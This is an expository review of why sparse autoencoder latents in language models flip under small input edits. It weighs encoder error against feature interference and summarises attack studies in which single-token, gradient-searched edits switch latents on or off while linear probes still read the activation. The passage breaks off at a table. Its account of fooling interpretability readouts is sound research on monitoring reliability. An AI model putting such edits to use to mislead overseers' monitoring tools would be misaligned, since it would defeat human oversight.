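# Why sparse autoencoder latents flip: encoder error or feature interference

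## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and what a latent flip is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units, or latents, from a pool of thousands or millions. Researchers describe each latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so one latent may stand for French text and another for mentions of dogs. They use the lists to study how a model works and to monitor what it is processing. Both uses become less reliable when a trivial edit to the input, such as changing one word, adds a latent to the list or removes one. Such a change is a latent flip, and it is often unclear whether the model or the autoencoder caused it.

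### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation vector $h$. The model's architecture fixes the vector's length $d$, which is typically a few thousand.

The obvious way to read $h$ is one coordinate (one neuron) at a time. This mostly fails, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their survey of the field. On this hypothesis a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

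$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and we assume that each feature has one direction. This assumption is convenient, but Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. There are documented cases of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions, and no single latent can capture these.

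### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than $d$ features by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. In one solution, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

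*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (any function from $h$ back to the feature values) must recover all of the features to a stated accuracy. The first condition distinguishes superposition from neurons responding to several features, which is often confused with it. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features, but the features are not in superposition because their directions still don't overlap.

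The smallest example of superposition puts two features in one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can read a positive $h$ as feature 1, a negative $h$ as feature 2 and zero as neither. It is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel to give $h = 0$. At $p = 0.05$ this happens on one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50% for any $p$.

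A second example from the same survey has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair of directions has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. If only one feature is present, the other two get negative readings. A decoder that sets negative values to zero removes them, and recovery is exact. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and $h = 0$. The network produces the same activation when no feature is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

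It is less certain how far this applies to large models. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to many things do not prove it, because they also occur in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable latents where there is no superposition, so finding such latents is not proof either.

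### The encoder, the decoder and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into latent values, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximate activation:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat h = D\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $a$ holds one score per latent, called the pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero, and the common choices (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) differ in how they set the cutoff. The vector $z$ is the code, with $n$ entries, and its support is the set of nonzero latents. Each of the $n$ columns of the dictionary matrix $D$ is an atom, the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Usually $n$ is several times $d$. This is a one-pass encoder, meaning that it computes the code by applying one linear map and then one fixed function.

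In the standard form, training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute latent values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, pushes most latents to zero. It needs a guard: without one, training could make every latent value tiny and every atom correspondingly long, which lowers the penalty without making the code any sparser. Researchers therefore usually hold the atoms at length one. The penalty also has a side effect, shrinkage, in which a latent takes too low a value even when its feature is plainly present. Neither term mentions the model's own features, and neither asks that similar activations get similar codes.

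The encoder is a fast substitute for an older calculation. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in 1996, takes a dictionary and searches for the best code for each activation separately:

$$z^\star \in \arg\min_{z}\; \tfrac12\,\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

This is least squares plus a sparsity penalty (the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ is left out for simplicity). A typical solver starts from $z = 0$, takes a step that improves the reconstruction, shrinks the small values to zero, and repeats until the code settles. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares this iterative procedure with a sparse autoencoder. The solver runs a new optimisation for every input, while the autoencoder is optimised only during training and then produces each code in a single step. The autoencoder's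 code may be worse than the best one, and this shortfall is called the amortization gap. The best code is the one that minimises this objective for this dictionary, but its latents can still correspond to nothing in the model.

### Why many codes fit one activation, and how sparsity picks one

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, the activation alone does not determine the code. Some combinations of atoms add up to zero, and adding any of them to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions has at least 126,976 linearly independent combinations of this kind.

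If the three directions in the plane form the dictionary, the codes $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,1)$ and any other $(1+t,\,t,\,t)$ produce the same activation, because the directions sum to zero. The sparsity penalty selects $t = 0$, where the sum of absolute values is smallest and only one latent is active.

Sparsity does not always identify the correct code. Suppose the three atoms sum to zero and the true code is $(1,1,0)$. If latents may be negative, $(0,0,-1)$ gives the same activation with fewer active latents, so the wrong code has the lower sparsity penalty. Most sparse autoencoders forbid negative values, which rules out this alternative. In general, the dictionary's atoms must also be different enough that no two sparse codes produce the same activation.

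A simple measure of how different the atoms are is coherence, the largest overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i^\top d_j| \qquad \text{for atoms of length one}$$

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) includes low coherence in its formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis, along with small supports and more atoms than dimensions. Coherence cannot be zero when the number of atoms $n$ exceeds the dimension $d$. By the Welch bound, it is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, which is exactly $\tfrac12$ for the three directions in the plane and only about 0.015 for 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. A learned dictionary's coherence can be far higher than this minimum.

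Coherence is easy to compute but crude, since it looks at atoms two at a time. When atoms far outnumber dimensions, guarantees that rest on it alone cover supports of a size around $\sqrt d$ at most, roughly 64 active latents in 4,096 dimensions. The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of atoms. It requires that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\,\|z\|_2^2 \qquad \text{for every } z \text{ with at most } s \text{ non-zero entries}$$

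*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this property makes sparse codes unique. Two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each differ in at most $2k$ entries. If the property holds for $s = 2k$ with $\delta_s$ below one, the dictionary cannot map their difference to zero, so the two codes must produce different activations. The three directions in the plane lack this property at $s = 3$, because the non-zero code $(1,1,1)$ maps to zero.

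Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once $d$ reaches the order of $k \ln(n/k)$. For a million atoms with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put this at about 920 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical model. They set an unknown constant factor to one, so their figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Learned dictionaries also aren't random, so each one would have to be checked for the property, and exact checks usually require too much computation to be feasible.

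Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish recovering the code, given a known dictionary, from recovering the dictionary itself. Even where restricted isometry holds, its guarantees cover only recovery of the code. A dictionary can have unique sparse codes and still consist of atoms that match none of the model's features.

### What counts as a flip

Let $x$ be an input and $x'$ a slightly altered version, and let $z_j(x)$ be the value of latent $j$ at a chosen token. Latent $j$ flips between $x$ and $x'$ if exactly one of $z_j(x)$ and $z_j(x')$ is zero. The model, the layer, the autoencoder and the place where the latent is read stay the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same yes-or-no measure for a single latent, altering one token.

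A flip can be correct under this definition. Changing one token can add a "not" to a sentence, and a latent for negation should flip when that happens. Li and colleagues assume that small edits make small changes in meaning, which is reasonable on average but not in cases like this.

A latent flips only when it turns on or off, regardless of how much its size changes. A drop from 0.05 to zero is a flip, but a drop from 5.0 to 0.4 is not, because the latent is still on. Shrinkage also changes sizes, so it matters here only when it reduces a value to zero.

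Differences between training runs are separate from flips, which are changes between two inputs under one dictionary. An autoencoder could in principle be perfectly steady from input to input even if a second training run produced quite different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that fail to recur have little individual effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions. These latents reflect low-dimensional regions of activation space that do recur, but each run divides those regions differently.

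A flip also doesn't imply that the model behaves differently. In ordinary use the autoencoder only reads the activation, and the model computes its output from $h$ whether or not any latent is on. In a related check on the activations themselves, Li and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read $h$ directly) to detect whether a prompt was harmful, whether a headline concerned business, whether a sentence was positive, and whether a text was about the arts. On the prompts altered by their attacks, the probes' miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset, so these broad properties mostly stayed readable in $h$. But a latent may stand for something much narrower than "business news", and that narrower property could have changed without any of these probes detecting it.

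### Four candidate causes

A flip on latent $j$ could come about in four ways.

1. The content of the activation really changed. The feature that latent $j$ stands for is present on one input and absent on the other, and the flip is correct.
2. Interference moved the reading. That feature kept its value, but other features came or went, and because their directions overlap with the one along which the encoder reads latent $j$, its score crossed the line.
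3. The encoder made an error. The dictionary has a suitable atom, and the best code on that dictionary would have kept latent $j$ in the same state for both inputs, but the one-pass encoder returned something else. A badly placed threshold belongs here too.
4. The dictionary is wrong. The atom blends several features, or covers only part of one, so that even the best possible code flips.

Feature absorption, a known failure of sparse autoencoders, illustrates the fourth. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that stays off on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. If "short" replaces "sharp" in a sentence, the general latent could flip, even though both words start with S.

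These causes can act together. Suppose latent $j$ turns on when its score exceeds 1.0, and its score is 1.1, of which 0.2 comes from another feature with an overlapping direction. If an edit removes that feature, the score drops to 0.9 and the latent turns off. Interference changed the score, but the latent turned off only because the margin was just 0.1, and a method that weighed the overlapping atoms against each other might have kept it on. Whether this flip is called "interference" or "encoder error" depends on which part one imagines fixing.

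Some flips are feature interference but not encoder error. In the plane with three directions, suppose features 1 and 2 are present with equal strength, and an edit adds feature 3 at that same strength. The activation becomes zero, and latents 1 and 2 switch off although their features are still present. The dictionary is exactly right, and no encoder could do better. In a toy network, we can confirm this by looking up the feature values. Nobody has those values for a language model, so even telling a real change from interference requires indirect evidence.

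## What attack studies have measured

Researchers study flips by editing a text and comparing the autoencoder's codes before and after. In an attack study, they search automatically for the small edit that changes the code most. Li and colleagues studied three language models and reported at the EACL conference in March 2026 that tiny edits can manipulate the codes "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". If that is right, the flips come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Their measurements are strong evidence that the codes change, but much weaker evidence that the activations barely change.

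### How the attacks worked

The study covers two autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B (16,000 and 65,000 latents), two on Gemma 2 9B (16,000 and 131,000) and one on Llama 3 8B (131,000). The Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU and the Llama one uses TopK. All five have one-pass encoders. The texts come from four datasets: harmful requests (AdvBench), news headlines (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST2) and short texts on art and science. The main experiments use one layer per model, somewhat past the middle.

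Each attack replaces one token of the text or adds one at the end. The search uses gradients to pick candidate tokens that should move the code in the desired direction, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Li and colleagues ran a separate attack for each position in the text and averaged the results.

They attacked both whole codes and single latents. For whole codes they measured overlap, the share of the $k$ strongest latents that two texts have in common:

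$$\text{overlap}(x, x') = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ latents with the highest values. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the overlap with the original text, and a targeted attack to raise the overlap with some unrelated text. Overlap only approximates a count of flips, because when more than $k$ latents are on, a latent can drop out of the top $k$ and still be above zero.

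A single-latent attack is meant to switch one chosen latent on or off. In the untargeted version, Li and colleagues chose the latents that were most or least active on the original text. In the targeted version, they chose latents whose state differed between the original and an unrelated text, so at least one text was known to produce the desired state.

### How much the codes changed

Changing one token cut the overlap with the original code to roughly 20–30%. In the targeted version, the change nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" left an overlap of 23.8%.

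In the four targeted examples that Li and colleagues print, the overlap in strongest latents between two unrelated texts was 27–29% before any attack. So an attacked headline shares about as few of its strongest latents with the original headline as an unrelated text would.

Attacks manipulated over 60% of the selected single latents, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a latent off. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in "Colgate to cut workforce" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. The attacks consistently failed at only one task, switching on the latents that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues think most of these are dead latents, which no input activates. These percentages describe latents chosen because they were extreme or known to change, so they don't estimate the rate for a latent picked at random.

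An attack shows the worst edit that a search can find, which may not reflect ordinary use. Li and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to generate 50 versions of a text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the autoencoder. But the synonyms flipped none of the selected single latents, in either direction, on any of the five autoencoders. The displaced latents must therefore have been others on the list, probably weaker ones with smaller margins, since the selected latents included the most active ones.

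This makes the synonym result less alarming than the attack result for someone who monitors one strong latent. It is still a problem for anyone who reads the whole list as a description of the text, because nearly a third of the list changes after a synonym swap such as "big" to "large".

### The probe test

Li and colleagues used the linear probes mentioned earlier, one for each model and dataset, to find out whether the model or the autoencoder had changed. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on unaltered texts, and they tested each on 600 attacked texts. The table breaks down the rise in the miss rate, in percentage points.

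| Model | Harmful request | Business news | Positive sentiment | Arts or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The rise is largest for sentiment in all three models, which makes sense because one word can easily change the tone of a short review. As a second check, Li and colleagues read the models' summaries of the original and attacked texts and rarely found the inserted tokens in them.

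They take these results to suggest that the attacks "do not substantially alter the base model's internal representations". They don't set out an argument that the autoencoder is at fault step by step, and they warn against reading the study as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. But an argument from the probes to that conclusion needs something like the following premises:

1. The probe still finds the broad property after the attack.
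2. If the probe still works, the activation has hardly changed.
3. If the activation has hardly changed, the features behind the flipped latents have hardly changed.
4. The code has changed a great deal.
5. If the code changes and the features behind it do not, the autoencoder is at fault.

The measurements support the first and the fourth. The other three are where I think the argument runs into trouble.

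### What a working probe says about the activation

A linear probe computes one number, $u^\top h$, where $u$ is its learned direction, and reports whether that number is above a cutoff. Any change in $h$ perpendicular to $u$ leaves the number unchanged. If $h$ has 4,096 dimensions, these changes span a 4,095-dimensional subspace.

A probe can miss large changes in an activation. For example, a probe that reads the first coordinate returns 1 for both $h = (1, 3, 0)$ and $h' = (1, 0, 3)$, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Thousands of narrower features could likewise appear or disappear without changing the probe's output.

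Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, provides a parallel case. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) keeps the autoencoder fixed and changes only the model's weights. As its title indicates, perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can look fine even when the latents have changed. An unchanged result on one coarse measure is therefore weak evidence that the latents are unchanged.

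There is also a reason to expect that the attacks moved the activation. A one-pass encoder is a fixed function, so identical activations always give identical codes, and the pre-activations obey

$$a' - a = W_{\text{enc}}\,(h' - h)$$

In the untargeted attack on whole codes, the search proposes tokens that lower the cosine similarity between $a$ and $a'$. By this equation, a token can lower this similarity only by changing $h$. The search therefore favours tokens that change $h$ a lot in the directions the encoder reads, and it does not reward leaving the rest of $h$ unchanged.

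The most direct check would be to measure the distance or cosine similarity between $h$ and $h'$, but neither the probe test nor the appendices report one. Suppose an activation consists of 100 equally strong features with perpendicular directions. If an edit replaces 75 of them with new ones, the cosine similarity falls to 0.25, whereas if it replaces only five, the similarity is 0.95. An overlap of 25% together with a similarity of 0.95 would therefore be hard to attribute to real changes in the features. Real activations are messier and often share a large component that keeps the similarity high for any pair of texts, so one would have to subtract the average activation first.

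### Whether the features stayed the same

Even a tiny movement of the activation can reflect a real change in which features are present. If one of the 100 features in the example disappears and nothing replaces it, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.995, but a latent for that feature should turn off.

Many of the edits also change what the text is about. One targeted attack changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", which no longer reports falling sales. When an edit puts a programming term into a headline, it makes sense for the model to represent software, and perhaps also broken grammar, so the latents for these should switch on under the definition of a correct flip. The summaries don't rule out that such flips are correct, because a model can represent an odd token at a middle layer and still leave it out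 of its summary.

Two further results in the study point to the model as the cause. Untargeted attacks worked better at deeper layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that small edits there can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the activations were barely affected. They also found that a text edited to attack one model still disturbed the codes of another, although less strongly. The second model has a different autoencoder, so the effect can't depend entirely on peculiarities of the first autoencoder, but it could still depend on a weakness that all one-pass encoders share.

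The best evidence for the other side comes from a handful of case studies. Li and colleagues picked latents with clear descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and attacked texts that strongly activated them. One latent responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, replacing an earlier "several" with "Mesozoic" switched this latent off at the word "hurled". The sentence still described a throw, so a real loss of the feature seems less likely here than in the altered headlines. But the description just summarizes the texts that activate the latent, and the latent may track something about the context that the odd word disrupted. A few chosen examples also can't show how common such cases are.

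### Encoder or dictionary

If the features behind some of the flipped latents stayed the same, the flips could be due to encoder errors, dictionary errors, or interference from the features that the new token introduced. The attacks don't distinguish between these causes because they never compute a better code with the same dictionary, as an encoder swap would.

Comparing the five autoencoders doesn't help much either. The trends were similar for JumpReLU and TopK, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one activation function. But the two types were used on different models, and Li and colleagues did not train matched pairs that differed only in activation function. They say related tools would be vulnerable too, likely because such tools lack structural constraints and are not trained for robustness. That explanation is plausible, but it could apply to the encoder, the dictionary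 or both.

### Later evidence without attacks

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often latents fail to fire on texts that nobody had designed to fool them. The study generated new texts similar to those that activate a latent, and checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. An accurate description therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will fire reliably, although failures this severe are far rarer than the attack results might suggest. The failures were only weakly related to how closely a latent's atom resembled its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. One would expect a stronger relation if overlap between atoms were the main cause.

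In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents stay on when a text is paraphrased. They trained TopK autoencoders mainly on the small language model GPT-2, had GPT-4o reword each text, and reviewed the rewordings by hand. With 12,288 latents, 128 of which could be active at once, latents that are active on more than half of all inputs stayed on in about 96% of cases. Rare latents, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, stayed on in only 58% of cases, and in 47% on a larger set of texts held back for a final check. The rate for rare latents was about 65% on Gemma 2 9B and 93% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with autoencoders that differed in how many latents they had and how many could be active at once.

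Latents with scores far above the cutoff were much more likely to stay selected after a paraphrase. Of those nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, against 0.6% of those farthest above it. The 94.1% figure probably overstates the number of flips. The tally contains almost exactly 128 entries per pair of texts, so it seems to include selected latents with scores of zero or less, which were already off. Still, the pattern fits the synonym test, where the strongest latents stayed on while much of the list changed.

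These numbers do not identify the cause either. Huang and colleagues concede that some rare latents may encode the wording itself, in which case a paraphrase should switch them off. They also averaged the activations over all tokens of a text before encoding them, although the autoencoder was trained on the activations of single tokens. Some of the instability could come from this mismatch.

For images, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes what it describes as a preliminary look at autoencoder latents under attack. No one appears to have published a repeat of the language-model attacks with an iterative encoder, and Huang and colleagues also tested only one-pass encoders.

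## Interference between features in the model

Most experiments on interference use small networks, where researchers know the features and can control how much they overlap. In these networks, overlap lets an attacker change the reading of a feature without changing the feature itself much. The experiments are good evidence that this can happen, but none of them used a language model, and nearly all of them measured the network's own outputs rather than an autoencoder's latents.

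### The readout formula

The simplest way to measure feature $j$ is to project the activation onto its direction. If all directions have length one and the activation is exactly a weighted sum of features, the result is

$$w_j^\top h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_j^\top w_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own value. The sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds its value times the cosine similarity between its direction and $w_j$. For example, if two other features each have a value of 1 and their directions have cosine similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 with $w_j$, the reading is 0.3 too high.

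An encoder need not read along the feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues give a version for any reading direction $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = (v_j^\top w_j)\,f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (v_j^\top w_i)\,f_i + v_j^\top \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. For a latent, $v_j$ is a row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. The interference therefore depends on how that row overlaps with the feature directions, and training can rotate the rows to reduce the interference.

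With more features than dimensions, no choice of rows removes interference entirely. Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error of any linear readout, for uncorrelated features of equal variance. With 131,072 such features in 4,096 dimensions, any linear readout leaves at least 97% of the features' total variance unexplained. A cutoff can remove most of this error, because almost all features are absent on any one input and most of the error consists of small false readings for absent features.

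### How small overlaps add up

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/64, or ±0.016. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their contributions to the reading of another feature mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$ in size. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, the total would be about 1.6, more than the feature itself would contribute at strength 1.

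Even typical interference can cause flips. Suppose an edit replaces 50 of the 100 active features with 50 others, and feature $j$ doesn't change. The interference on latent $j$ then typically changes by about 0.16, up or down. A latent with a score 0.1 above its cutoff would turn off about a quarter of the time, while one with a score 1.0 above it would almost never turn off. This fits the synonym and paraphrase results, but they don't single out interference as the cause, because a latent near its cutoff is sensitive to any disturbance. Real feature directions also aren't random, and related features can overlap far more than 0.016.

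An attacker who can choose the signs of the changes can produce a much larger false reading than random changes would. If the attacker changes 10,000 features by 0.01 each, always in the direction that raises the reading of feature $j$, the total is $10{,}000 \times 0.01/64 \approx 1.6$, compared with about 0.016 for random signs. Gorton and Lewis (2025) describe this mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Networks can learn negative biases that suppress small false readings, but a coordinated sum can be large enough to overcome the bias.

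Suppose an attack slightly alters 10,000 features. If the feature directions are evenly spread and each change is proportional to its feature's overlap with $w_j$, the changes add up to a movement of the activation $h$ straight along $w_j$, which feature $j$ could have produced by itself. Sparse coding would still attribute the movement to feature $j$, because one active feature is a much sparser explanation than 10,000 slightly altered ones. If an edit instead adds twenty features at full strength, the true code is still sparse, and a method that weighs the atoms against each other might recover it.

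### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues reported the first evidence that interference between features makes a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their networks compress a list of sparse features $x$ into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so only that feature affects its own reconstruction. With superposition, the row looks like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, so an attacker can also alter the first feature's reconstruction by changing the other features.

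"Toy Models of Superposition" limited adversarial attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient search worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and give no gradient. The best attack on each feature was therefore calculated from the weights, and the most harmful one was used. The model's vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

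We would expect this if we ignore the ReLU and the bias, because an attack of length $\eta$ along a row of $W^\top W$ moves the reading by $\eta$ times the length of the row. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the row is $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$. Its squared length is 2.5, which is also the number of features per dimension, so the squared error grows in proportion to that number. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to extend the result to real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

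Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, because networks trained on sparser features use more superposition. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability to the calculated attacks was about 0.99. Vulnerability to gradient attacks also rose overall, but it dipped where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions).

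Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it may be due to the sign of the interference. When one feature of an antipodal pair is present, the other's reading is strongly negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and a small perturbation can't make it positive. If this is right, vulnerability depends on how much positive interference exceeds the cutoff, and the total amount of overlap is a poor guide to it. The same would apply to latents, because their encoders also discard negative scores.

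In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated part of this work and studied adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features, and each remaining feature had a total interference close to −1. Elimadi takes this as a sign of antipodal pairs, which would support the idea that such pairs are especially robust. But the pentagon also gives a total of −1, since $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.81 - 0.81 = -1$, and so does any set of unit directions that sum to zero, so the result doesn't establish what causes the dip.

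Varying sparsity also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged this drawback and used adversarial training as a second test, because it changes the amount of superposition at a fixed sparsity. Adversarial training lowered both superposition and vulnerability. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

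The evidence from a larger network, the image classifier ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody can set its superposition directly, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. At equal sparsity, the error was lower for more robust versions of the classifier. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but Shi and colleagues object that possible confounds are untested. For instance, adversarial training might simplify activations in a way that helps any method reconstruct them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a different measure, the entropy of latent activity, and reports that adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is easy for the size of the network. Both measures rely on sparse autoencoders, so autoencoder errors could distort either one.

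In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The multi-step attack therefore switched on at least 225 latents on average. Gorton and Lewis attribute the increase to interference. But the attack is designed to change what the classifier computes, so many of the new latents could correctly reflect the changed activation, and encoder errors could have added others.

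### A classifier with known features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the best attack and check whether it had changed the right answer. The input has one block of numbers for each of $k$ classes. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest lie between 0 and 1, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and computes a score for each class:

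$$h = W_e x, \qquad z_c = w_c^\top h$$

An attack $\delta$ from class $a$ to class $b$ should raise $z_b - z_a$ as much as possible for its length. It changes this difference by $(w_b - w_a)^\top W_e\,\delta$. An inner product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best attack is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for class $c$ enter $h$ along roughly the same direction $w_c$ that the network uses to score the class. The best attack therefore changes those inputs in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_b - w_a)$. This product is zero for every class except $a$ and $b$ if all class directions are perpendicular, but when they overlap, changing the inputs of unrelated classes also helps the attack.

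Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in a plane, where classes 1 and 2 have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, it overlaps equally with both, so it plays no part in an attack from class 1 to class 2. If it has the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, lowering a class 3 input by 0.1 raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by 0.14, even though the evidence for class 3 doesn't affect which of those two has the larger sum.

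Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. However, in a linear network, $W_e^\top(w_b - w_a)$ is the gradient of the score difference, so gradient search should end up near it whether or not the classes overlap, which makes the match less informative. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula doesn't by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

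The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the predicted class without also changing the correct one. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Some of that drop could come from the task itself, since the largest sums tend to be closer together when there are more classes. In a third control, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

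They also tested whether attacks on one network worked on another that started from different random weights. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when classes tended to appear in pairs, and to 98% when a correlation pattern across all classes led every network to nearly the same arrangement. Shared arrangements could also help explain why Li and colleagues' edits transferred between language models.

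Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but they don't claim it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to be the main weakness in some networks with too few dimensions and a secondary one elsewhere.

### Image classifiers

The next test used vision transformers, which are image classifiers with many nonlinear layers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the final class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the change in the pixels pushed the score of each class $c$ with the value predicted from the geometry, $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ is the class the attack produced. They excluded $s$ and $t$ from the comparison because those would match by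 construction.

The table has the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The accuracies come from a separate evaluation of the same design.

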